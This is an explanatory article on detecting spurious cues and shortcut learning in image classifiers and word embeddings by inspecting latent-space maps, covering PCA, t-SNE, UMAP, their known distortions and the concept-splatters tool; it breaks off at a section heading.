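# Finding spurious learning strategies by visual inspection of latent spaces in image classifiers and word embeddings

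## Latent spaces and shortcuts

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck", and represents each picture internally as a list of numbers. A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, learned from the words that occur around it. These numbers can serve as coordinates, placing each picture or word in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, called the latent space. Items that the model treats as similar lie close together in it. Researchers draw these points on a flat map and look at which ones form groups, to try to find out whether a model has learned what its makers intended or a shortcut that happened to work, such as relying on a watermark, a background or the equipment of a particular hospital.

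### From an image to a class score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers of small computing units, or neurons. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, describes the calculation in each unit. The unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant. In many classifiers, units in the hidden layers (those between input and output) then replace negative results with zero. The weights start out random. During training, the network processes images whose correct category is known, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

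The numbers that come out of the last hidden layer are the image's feature vector. In the convolutional network that Rauber and colleagues trained (a type that applies the same small set of weights at many positions in the picture), the feature vector has 512 entries. The output layer turns it into one class score per category:

score of class *c* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the entries of the feature vector, and each class *c* has its own weights *w* and constant *b*. The network predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function usually converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

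An image can therefore affect the answer only through its feature vector, and the output weights determine how much each entry counts for each class. So a feature vector can contain information to which the output layer gives no weight.

Nobody decides in advance what the entries of a latent vector stand for. Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) point out in *Embedding Projector* that the individual axes of a latent space typically have no set meaning, unlike a column in an ordinary data table, which might hold a person's age. People therefore look at distances between whole vectors. Training gives those distances some order. Rauber and colleagues drew maps of feature vectors for photographs of house-number digits and counted how many of each point's six nearest neighbours on the map belonged to the same digit class. For one of their networks, the average share rose from 21 per cent before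 training to 67 per cent after it.

### How word2vec learns from neighbouring words

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced two versions of word2vec, a family of word embeddings developed at Google. One averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. The other, the skip-gram model, uses one word to predict the words within a certain distance before and after it.

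The skip-gram model keeps two vectors per word, *v* for the word as input and *u* for the word as a possible neighbour. To estimate how likely "river" is to occur near "boat", it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The larger this sum, the higher the probability:

p(river | boat) = exp(*u*_river · *v*_boat) / sum of exp(*u*_x · *v*_boat) over every word *x* in the vocabulary

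Training changes the vectors so that word pairs that occur together in the text get higher probabilities. Calculating these probabilities takes a lot of computation because the sum in the denominator runs over a vocabulary of 100,000 words or more. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) therefore replaced the task with one that needs less computation, in which the model distinguishes a true neighbour from a handful of words drawn at random.

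Words with similar neighbours require the model to make similar predictions, so they end up with similar vectors. In examples from *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), "lake" lies near "river" and "school" lies near "university". No one tells the model what a word means. Mikolov and colleagues describe a word's vector as a representation of the contexts in which the word appears.

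### Spurious cues and shortcuts

Training a classifier reduces its errors on the training images, and it can do so using any property that helps predict the labels. A spurious cue is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of the concept the classifier is supposed to learn. If most photographs of cows show grass, grass is a spurious cue for "cow". A shortcut is a learned strategy that relies on such a cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts by their effect, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For example, a network that relies on grass to recognize cows misclassifies a cow on a beach.

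Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate research communities study the same fault under different names and mostly cite only their own work. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to signals unrelated to the arithmetic. A Clever Hans strategy is a shortcut that gives right answers for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Delzer and Bender also write that when several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on the ones that are easy to fit, such as a background texture, a colour cast or a watermark.

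Image classifiers are usually tested by splitting the available images at random, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the other. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training images, but it misses a shortcut, because a random split carries the spurious cue into both parts in the same proportion.

Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on new images made the same way, so accuracy on those images can't be used to determine which rule a network has learned. A simple network trained on the data did very well on such images, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers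 broke the link between position and category, because it had learned to go by position.

A test set that differs systematically from the training data can therefore expose a shortcut, but someone has to know which difference to introduce. That is easy with stars and moons, but less so with medical images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, since large datasets have systematic biases too. Inspecting latent spaces is useful in practice because a map of the space might suggest which cue to test before the model fails at a new hospital.

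### In the data, encoded, used

Suppose a fruit packer trains a classifier to tell apples from pears. Out of habit, the staff photograph 95% of the apples on a blue tray and 95% of the pears on a white one. One could make three claims about the tray, and each needs its own evidence.

- The tray colour goes with the label in the data. Anyone can establish this by counting photographs, without a model.
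- The tray colour is encoded in the latent space, meaning that one can read it off the feature vectors. To establish this one needs the vectors, and a map on which blue-tray and white-tray pictures form separate groups is one sign of it.
- The classifier uses the tray colour, meaning that its output changes when the tray changes and everything else stays the same. To establish this one has to change the tray.

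A very small model shows how the last two can differ. Its feature vector has two entries, one for how round the fruit is and one for how blue the tray is. The pear score is always zero, so the answer is "apple" whenever the apple score is positive. Classifier A computes its apple score as 2 × roundness − 1 and gives blueness a weight of zero. Classifier B computes its apple score as roundness + 3 × blueness − 2.

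| Photograph | Roundness | Blueness | Apple score, A | Apple score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on blue tray | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Pear on white tray | 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Apple on white tray | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Pear on blue tray | 0.2 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

On a test set with the packer's usual mix of trays, A is right 100 per cent of the time and B 95 per cent, which many people would accept as a good result. At a packing house that has only white trays, B classifies every apple as a pear. The feature vectors of A and B are identical, so any map drawn from them is too. The map would show the tray colour plainly, but it would not show that only B has a shortcut.

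If a classifier built this way uses the tray, its feature vector must encode the tray, since the tray can only affect the score through that vector. But the vector can encode the tray without the classifier using it. A model may also fail to learn a cue that is present in the data. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not, by design, have learned the position rule for stars and moons. Real classifiers also differ in whether they use a given cue. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) cut a copyright tag out of horse photographs, which significantly weakened one classifier's decision but left another's virtually unchanged.

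### What "spurious" means for word embeddings

Word2vec has no class labels for a spurious cue to correlate with, so it is natural to look for spurious relationships in the distances between words instead. People use word embeddings on the assumption that nearby words are related in meaning. If two words are close for another reason, such as both being rare, their closeness is spurious.

This is a looser standard than the one for classifiers, because word vectors are trained to predict neighbouring words, and a vector that reflects some regularity other than meaning may do this perfectly well. Mikolov and colleagues expected words to be similar in several ways at once, and they cite earlier work that found words with the same endings close together in part of the space. That grouping is a defect for someone who wants synonyms, but it may help someone building a grammar checker. Whether a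 property is used also has to be judged differently. A word vector doesn't classify anything by itself, so a property can be used only once another program, such as a search engine or a classifier of film reviews, takes the vectors as its input.

### A short history of similarity maps

A similarity map is a two-dimensional scatterplot of feature vectors or word vectors, meant to place items near each other when the model treats them as similar. Mikolov and colleagues published one in 2013 that showed countries and their capitals, reduced from 1,000 dimensions to two. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy made an early map for images in about 2014. In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, he computed a vector of 4,096 numbers for each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. He then arranged the photographs themselves on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep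 similar items together. He warned that 4,096 dimensions cannot be reduced to two exactly, and in one version he drew red borders between neighbouring pictures whose full vectors are far apart.

Such maps served mostly as illustrations until Rauber and colleagues, in a paper accepted in July 2016, used them to investigate what a network had learned. On their map of the house-number digits, each digit class formed two groups. They selected points, looked at the corresponding images, and found that one group held dark digits on a light background and the other held light digits on a dark one. The network had clearly encoded contrast, though contrast is not a spurious cue here because both kinds of image occur in every class. They then removed this difference by reducing the images to their edges, and trained again. The double groups disappeared, and accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for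 a simple network and 0.65 for a convolutional one. These results fit their interpretation, but an edge filter also removes colour and shading, so the gain cannot be attributed to contrast alone.

In the same year Smilkov and colleagues at Google released the Embedding Projector, a web page for viewing such maps. Engineers and researchers they had interviewed at the company wanted to inspect the neighbours of a point, find large groups, and look for meaningful directions, such as the one from "man" to "woman". Users can rotate and zoom the map, click a point to list its nearest neighbours and their distances, recompute the map for a selected group, and show images in place of dots. The list is useful because it does not depend on the quality of the map. *InfoCIR* (2026) describes the Projector as one of the first practical interfaces of its kind.

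Later tools mainly handle more data. *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023) works like an online street map, with contour lines that mark dense regions and automatic labels that become more specific as the user zooms in. *LatentFlow* (2026) still cites it as the example of a scatterplot that scales to millions of points. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apple's open-source tool of the same name draws up to four million points smoothly in a browser. For someone looking for shortcuts, its more useful feature is probably the link between the map and the other columns of a dataset. If one column records the hospital, a user can colour the points by hospital and see at once whether the groups follow it. If nobody recorded a watermark, the user still has to open the images to find it. Neither paper tested how well people can do this, as both illustrated their tools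 with invented users (a wine analyst in *Embedding Atlas*) and left user studies to later work.

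## How feature vectors become a two-dimensional map

A feature vector with 512 entries is a point in 512 dimensions, but a similarity map has only two. Every method of dimensionality reduction therefore discards some information, and readers need to know what is lost to interpret a map properly. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such maps for interactive data analysis. Of the 18 methods it found, t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31. PCA is much older and simpler than either, and knowing how it works makes the other two easier to understand.

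### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in the latent space along which the vectors vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to that one. Each item gets two coordinates:

*z*₁ = *a*₁ · (*x* − *m*) and *z*₂ = *a*₂ · (*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is the item's feature vector, *m* is the average of all the feature vectors, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two directions, each of length one. The dot means the same as in the word2vec formula.

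Projection can shrink the distance between two points but can't increase it, so points are at least as far apart in the latent space as they are on the PCA map. Points that overlap on the map may still differ greatly in a direction the map leaves out.

How much a PCA map leaves out depends on the data. The review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes PCA maps of several datasets. For 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers, the map's two directions captured 6.6 per cent of the variance, and the map was a blur. For 23,800 mouse brain cells, they captured 49 per cent of the variance left after preprocessing, and the map clearly showed three major classes of cell.

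### t-SNE step by step

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). The method focuses on preserving neighbours because a flat map generally can't reproduce all the distances between points in a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be the same distance apart, but in a plane only three can. There is also far more room at a moderate distance from a point in ten dimensions than on a flat map, so a map that shows close neighbours at the right distances has too little space for the moderately distant points. In SNE, an earlier method, this crushed the points together in the middle and prevented gaps from forming between groups.

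t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. Imagine that point *i* picks one other point as its neighbour at random, and that closer points are more likely picks. The probability that it picks point *j* is

p(j|i) = exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / sum of exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ|² / 2σᵢ²) over every other point *k*

where |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| is the distance between the two feature vectors and σᵢ is the width of a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on point *i*. Points several widths away have almost no chance.

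The user doesn't set the widths directly, but chooses a number called the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each point should have. For each point, the program then searches for the width that gives this perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −sum of p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) over all *j*

If a point's probability is spread equally over 30 neighbours and is zero for all other points, its perplexity is exactly 30. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as the typical range. The search produces narrower bell curves where points are denser.

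Since the widths differ, *i* may be likely to pick *j* while *j* is unlikely to pick *i*. t-SNE averages the two, with *n* as the number of points:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

The similarity of two points on the map uses a different curve, the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly than the bell curve. If *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ are the positions on the map,

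qᵢⱼ = (1 + |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|²)⁻¹ / sum of (1 + |*y*ₖ − *y*ₗ|²)⁻¹ over all pairs *k* ≠ *l*

The program then moves the points around to make the *q* values match the *p* values as closely as it can. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ) over all pairs

The two kinds of error affect this loss differently. A pair with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01, meaning true neighbours drawn too far apart, adds about 0.23, while a pair with the values swapped adds about −0.02. Drawing distant points close together raises the loss only because the *q* values must add up to one, so a larger *q* for that pair leaves less for the others.

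The points start at random positions near the centre. At each step, every point moves as if springs connected it to all the others, pulling it towards points that are too far away on the map and pushing it away from points that are too close. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied all the *p* values by four. This gathers groups into tight clumps with empty space between them, so the clumps can still change places.

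### A threefold distance becomes a tenfold one

The mismatch between the two curves strongly affects how a map looks. If a point has a bell curve of width 1 and neighbours at distances 1 and 3, the neighbours' weights are exp(−1/2) and exp(−9/2), so the nearer one weighs exp(4), or about 55, times as much.

Suppose the nearer neighbour is at distance 1 on the map. The Student-t kernel gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 1²) = 1/2. The farther neighbour needs a weight 55 times smaller, about 1/109, so 1 + *d*² must be about 109 and *d* about 10.4. The farther neighbour, which was three times as far away in the feature space, is therefore about ten times as far away on the map. SNE, which used a bell curve for the map as well as for the feature space, would have put it at about 2.2.

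This simplified calculation fixes the width by hand instead of deriving it from the perplexity, and it uses only one point's probabilities, without the averaging. It also ignores the pull and push of all the other points, which usually make an exact match impossible. The factor of ten depends on where the nearer neighbour ends up, but an exact match for these two neighbours always requires the farther one to be at least exp(2), or about 7.4, times as far away on the map as the nearer one, so wide gaps on a t-SNE map come partly from the formula.

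### UMAP's graph and its two main settings

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the calculation can be described as drawing a network. UMAP links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, and *k* is the first of the two main settings, `n_neighbors`. The link from *i* to *j* has the weight

w(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the points, ρᵢ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and the program adjusts σᵢ until the weights of *i*'s links add up to log₂ *k*. Because of the subtraction, the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of one, however far away it is, so even an isolated point has a full-strength link to something. UMAP then merges the two directions of each link:

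wᵢⱼ = w(j|i) + w(i|j) − w(j|i) × w(i|j)

On the map, the similarity of two points is

vᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|^(2b))

The program works out the constants *a* and *b* from the other main setting, `min_dist`, which controls how tightly points may pack together. With both constants at 1, this is the same curve that t-SNE uses. UMAP places the points so as to reduce the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

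sum of wᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ / vᵢⱼ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log((1 − wᵢⱼ) / (1 − vᵢⱼ)) over all pairs

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. To save time, the program computes the push for only a random sample of pairs. The tutorial *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) discusses this technique.

A low `n_neighbors` brings out small local groups, and a high one gives more weight to the broader arrangement. Changing `min_dist` makes the clumps tighter or looser without changing the links in the network, so how compact a UMAP clump looks depends partly on this setting. De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP produces more compact clusters than t-SNE because it uses stronger attraction, while other differences, such as the exact link weights, matter little. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster,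 also traces the main difference between the two methods to how UMAP lays out the map rather than how it models neighbours.

### Neighbours are the safest thing to read

t-SNE and UMAP both try to keep neighbours together, and on the whole they succeed. De Bodt and colleagues applied six methods to four datasets and counted how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space were still among its ten nearest on the map. t-SNE kept the most. PCA and an older distance-preserving method, multidimensional scaling, did best at keeping the overall pattern of distances.

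Van der Maaten and Hinton tested the same thing indirectly with 6,000 handwritten digits. They gave each digit the label of its nearest neighbour. The label was wrong for 5.75 per cent of the digits when they found neighbours using the original 784 pixel values, and for 5.13 per cent when they used positions on a t-SNE map. At least for digits, reducing the data to two dimensions lost hardly any information about which images belong together.

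Another map showed photographs of 40 people, ten of each. Some people's photographs split into two groups, usually because the person faced another way, had a very different expression or wore glasses in some of them. The map was made from pixel values, without a trained network, but someone checking a classifier for shortcuts would look for the same kind of split. For example, if the classifier's feature vectors separate people with glasses from people without them, that is worth investigating.

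Even so, neighbours on the map are only candidates for neighbours in the original feature space. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) cites a proof that any method that maps data to a small, fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all datasets.

### Sizes, gaps and the number of groups

In Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson ran t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, both appeared about the same size on the map. This happens because the perplexity search uses wider bell curves in the sparse cluster, which cancels the difference in density.

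They then made three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the map showed this arrangement well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the arrangement well. Nobody knows the arrangement of real data beforehand, so the gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map can't be trusted.

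The number of clusters in the map is also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single featureless cloud in 100 dimensions. At perplexity 2 the map appeared to show dramatic clusters, and at perplexity 30 the points spread out evenly. Someone who tries many settings and keeps the most striking map could easily choose one that shows false clusters.

Sensible settings don't remove the problem, as Bergam and colleagues prove. Suppose one adds the same constant *C* to every squared distance in a dataset. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies every term above and below the line by exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the map. Adding 100 to the squared distances in the earlier example gives:

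| | Distance to nearer neighbour | Distance to farther neighbour | Ratio of distances | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1 | 3 | 3 | 55 |
| With 100 added to each squared distance | 10.05 | 10.44 | 1.04 | 55 |

A 4 per cent difference in distance now has the same effect on the map as a threefold difference. Bergam and colleagues use this to show that any t-SNE map with well-separated clusters could also have come from data in which the clusters hardly differ. They built such an "impostor" dataset from a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The distances between the impostor's points were nearly all the same, but its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

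The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so every point still has the same nearest neighbours. The proof therefore doesn't undermine using a map to find neighbours, but it shows that a map is a risky guide to how distinct a group is. If blue-tray and white-tray fruit form two separate groups on a map, the tray colour may dominate the latent space or make only a slight but consistent difference to it.

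Researchers often run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading 30 or 50 directions. The two maps are then no longer identical, but in tests by Bergam and colleagues, datasets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar maps. UMAP also produced much the same clusters for the cell data and its impostor, but placed them differently.

### Hidden groups and outliers

A map can also fail to show groups that exist. Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to map 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and it separated the clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map but stayed visible with PCA. In so many dimensions, the centre is closer to most points than they are to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point and took up much of the probability that t-SNE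 assigns to neighbours. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several changed the shapes of its clusters considerably.

The researchers chose that point to cause this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens by chance. But Bergam and colleagues cite 2021 work in which t-SNE, at reasonable settings, failed to show clear clusters that existed in real datasets. Overlap on a map is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't encode a property.

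The sources disagree about outliers, meaning points far from all the others. Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding them, mainly because participants in an earlier user study did best with these methods. Bergam and colleagues prove that no finished t-SNE map can place one point extremely far from the rest. On a set of financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent ones in with the ordinary ones, while PCA kept most of them apart. For judging how extreme a point is on a t-SNE map, the proof matters more than the user study. An image unlike anything else in the dataset may appear at the edge of a group, so someone looking for it should check its distance to its nearest neighbour in the full space.

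Researchers often ignore such limits in published work. Jeon and colleagues consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging how dense clusters are, how far apart they lie or how well classes separate. In the papers they reviewed, people used the methods for all of these tasks, and 44 per cent gave no reason for their choice of method. Three of the 12 practitioners they interviewed said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticise anything else. Almost none of the papers reported their settings, so the review rated them by method alone and may have counted some careful uses as misuse.

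### The case for using the maps anyway

Some proofs also support t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that points from the same well-separated cluster move towards each other during the early steps, when the *p* values are multiplied. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, pointed out that this didn't rule out whole clusters landing on top of one another. Bergam and colleagues credit the 2018 analysis with extending the guarantee to a broad range of data with well-separated clusters. So clusters that are distinct enough in the data will appear on the map. But it doesn't follow that clusters on the map are distinct in the data, which is what someone looking at a map needs to know.

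The property that makes impostors possible also helps t-SNE show clusters in noisy data. Random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE is unaffected by a constant added to them all. When Bergam and colleagues placed two clusters in more and more dimensions, from 250 to 4,000, the distances became more alike, but the map hardly changed. A method that reproduced distances faithfully would have shown the clusters less and less clearly.

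De Bodt and colleagues, who include UMAP's first author Leland McInnes, defend the maps mainly as a way to find things that nobody thought to look for. They compare the maps to a microscope and list discoveries people have made with them, including duplicated samples, wrong labels, clusters of retracted papers and batch effects. Batch effects are differences caused by how a laboratory processed its samples, and are very similar to the hospital cue in the pneumonia detector. De Bodt and colleagues also point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism than the maps, although they arguably distort the data more.

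Their defence depends on using a pattern on a map only to suggest a hypothesis, which then needs a separate test. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise warns against taking UMAP findings at face value without an experiment. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers frequently use such maps to confirm ideas as well as to form them.

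### Checking a group without relying on the plane

A suspicious group on a map may not exist in the latent space. Several checks can determine whether it does, but none can show whether the classifier uses the property that the group's members share.

The simplest way to check whether a group on the map also exists in the full feature space is to look up nearest neighbours using the full feature vectors. Suppose 50 of 5,000 X-rays form a small island on the map, and all the ones a user opens show the same metal token. For each of the 50, the user finds the ten nearest images by full distance and counts how many belong to the island. If the grouping were unrelated to distance in the full space, about one in 100 of these neighbours would belong to it. If eight in ten do, the island exists in the full space too. The user should also look at the distances themselves, because every image has a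 nearest neighbour, even one that resembles nothing else. De Bodt and colleagues add that the choice of distance can affect the result. For example, the lengths of the vectors affect straight-line distance but not cosine distance, which depends only on their directions.

Rerunning the map with different random starts and several perplexities also takes little compute. Wattenberg and colleagues did this with a knotted loop of points. At perplexity 2, three of five runs broke the loop in different places, while at perplexity 50 all five gave the same picture. A group that vanishes in most runs deserves little trust, but even a group that survives is still open to Bergam and colleagues' objection, because their impostors produce the same maps as the original at every perplexity.

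Neighbourhood statistics summarise the whole dataset without a plot. To compute the k* distribution, one goes through each image's neighbours from nearest to farthest and records the rank of the first one with a different label. If most images in a class have high ranks, the class forms a compact region, whereas mostly low ranks mean that it is scattered in small pieces or mixed with other classes. The same method can test for a suspected cue. If X-rays are labelled by hospital instead of diagnosis, high ranks mean that the network's feature vectors group them by hospital. The highest possible rank depends on the size of the group, so comparisons need groups of similar size or a baseline from shuffled labels.

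Topological summaries measure the separation that t-SNE conceals. One such method, persistent homology, links every pair of points within a distance *r* of each other. As *r* increases, points join into groups, and the groups then join each other. The method records the values of *r* at which each group forms and merges. If links of length 1 are enough to connect each of two groups internally, and the shortest distance between the groups is 3, they remain separate from *r* = 1 to *r* = 3. With 100 added to the squared distances, they remain separate only from 10.05 to 10.44, so persistent homology detects the difference. However, a few stray points between two groups can link them early. De Bodt and colleagues recommend persistent homology for confirming loops but regard reliable confirmation of clusters as an open problem.

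All these checks treat an image as a single vector, which mixes the object with its background. Searching by image region avoids this. The earlier layers of a convolutional network compute a separate vector for each position in the image, so a user can mark one region, such as the corner with the metal token, and search other images for the regions with the most similar vectors. If the results are corners with tokens from many X-rays, the layer encodes the token. If they are dark corners without tokens, the token probably wasn't what made the images similar.

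## Comparing the map with human categories: concept splatters

Researchers have to notice a suspicious group before they can check it, which is hard on a large map. ImageNet's validation set, which is used to test classifiers, has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Colouring the points by class doesn't help much, because people struggle to tell more than about twelve colours apart. Drawing one dot per class, at the average position of its images, gives a readable map but hides any split within a class, and such a split may be the only visible sign of a shortcut.

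*Concept splatters* (Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner, 2022) presents a web tool that outlines the regions of the map where images of one human category lie close together, called concept splatters. Users choose how broad the categories are, so they can start with "organism" and "artifact" and narrow down to single kinds of fish. The tool can also display word2vec vectors, but the finding most relevant to shortcuts comes from ImageNet.

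### From points to outlines

The tool starts from an ordinary similarity map made with UMAP. Grossmann and colleagues set `n_neighbors` to 30 and `min_dist` to 0.2 to balance local detail against the overall arrangement.

The human categories come from a tree. For ImageNet, this tree is WordNet, a hand-made database that groups words by meaning and arranges the meanings from general to specific (animal, fish, tench). The program attaches each image to the entries that match its label. The user then picks a starting entry, and every entry directly below it becomes a category with its own colour.

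WordNet isn't a perfect tree. The word "dog" matches seven entries, including an informal term for a man, and the entry for the animal belongs under both canines and domestic animals. The program copies entries that belong in more than one place to each of them, which briefly confused some people who tried the tool.

For each category, the program then estimates how densely the category's images lie at every position on the map. It places a small bell-shaped hill on each image and adds up the heights:

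density of category *i* at position *x* = 1 / (|Sᵢ| × *h*) × sum of K((*x* − *x*ₛ) / *h*) over every image *s* in Sᵢ

Here Sᵢ is the set of images in the category, |Sᵢ| is the number of images in that set, *x*ₛ is the position of image *s*, and K is a bell curve. The bandwidth *h* sets the curve's width. The program outlines every region where the density is above a threshold *t*, so one category can have several separate outlines.

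The user can change both settings, which affect how many regions appear. Suppose a category forms two tight clumps of equal size, three units apart on the map. At *h* = 2 the hills merge into a single peak, and no threshold separates the clumps. At *h* = 1 the density halfway between them is about 64 per cent of the density at the clumps, so a threshold between those two levels gives two regions. Raising *t* shrinks all the regions, and small isolated ones may disappear.

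The formula also divides by the size of the category, so a small group may get no outline in a large category. Suppose the fruit packer has 1,000 photographs of apples, and the 50 apples on white trays form a tight island. With *h* = 1 and a standard bell curve, whose peak height in two dimensions is about 0.159, the density there is 50/1,000 × 0.159, or about 0.008. With a threshold of 0.005, the island gets its own outline. If the user looks at all fruit instead, a category with 10,000 photographs, the same 50 images produce a density of only 0.0008 and get no outline. A user who looks only at the fruit category could easily miss them.

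The tool partly makes up for this. When a user selects a category, up to 1,000 of its scattered images appear as single dots, and the user can draw a loop around any part of the map to see what is in it.

### Titles, sample images and two ratios

Each region gets a title and a small panel of sample images. The title is the most specific tree entry that covers at least 95 per cent of the images in the region. To choose the samples, the program ranks the labels in the region and shows one image for each of the top nine at most. Grossmann and colleagues use two different ratios to measure how relevant a category is to a region:

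share = images of the category in the region / all images in the region

coverage = images of the category in the region / all images of the category

The share determines which labels get a sample image, while the coverage determines how strongly each category lights up in the tree when the user points at a region. The two can differ widely. If a region contains 40 of the 50 goldfish photographs and 4,000 photographs of other animals, goldfish have a coverage of 80 per cent but a share of about 1 per cent.

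The title can't name a spurious cue, because WordNet classifies the things that labels refer to and has no category for fish that someone is holding or apples on a white tray. Users have to spot the cue in the sample images, and a region with four labels gets only four samples. If half the images in that region showed a hand, four random samples would all show one in 1 case out of 16, so on a map with many regions, some will look uniform by chance. A separate detail view shows up to six images for each subcategory, so it's worth opening before drawing any conclusion.

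When a user clicks on an entry in the tree, the map keeps only the images under that entry and outlines the categories one level down. Users can also have UMAP compute new positions for the remaining images alone. Categories that seemed to overlap may then separate, because the first map had to fit all 50,000 images into the plane and could not keep all neighbours close together. Recalculating also changes the distances, so how isolated a group looks depends partly on which other images are on the map. One participant in the user study had slight trouble keeping his bearings because a group of fish moved much closer to the other fish.

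### Which patterns hint at a shortcut

Grossmann and colleagues assume that the outlines show whether a network has learned the categories people expect. If each category forms one compact region of its own, the network separates them as intended. If two regions overlap, the network may be unable to distinguish the two categories. If one category splits into several regions, the network represents some of its members quite differently from others. A small region far from the rest of its category is a rare subgroup.

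Splits are the pattern the paper links to shortcuts. A watermark that appears on only some pictures of a class, or a background that varies within it, could split the class. Small isolated regions are suspicious for the same reason, since they are splits in which one part is tiny. But ambiguous labels, wrong labels and real variety can also split a category. On the ImageNet map, "organism" forms one region with mammals and birds and another with invertebrates and reptiles, and vehicles lie apart from other artifacts, but neither is a fault. A broad category usually contains different kinds of things, so a split is more suspicious in a narrow class such as a single species.

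A shortcut can also produce a map that looks successful. If the fruit packer had photographed every apple on blue and every pear on white, apples and pears would probably form two compact regions, and the user would have no reason to look further. With 5 per cent of the fruit on the wrong tray, the exceptions may form an island or end up among the other fruit. The method can reveal the shortcut only if the data contain such exceptions. The outlines come from the feature vectors alone, so they would be the same for the apple classifier that ignores the tray and the one that relies on it.

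### The check on Fashion-MNIST

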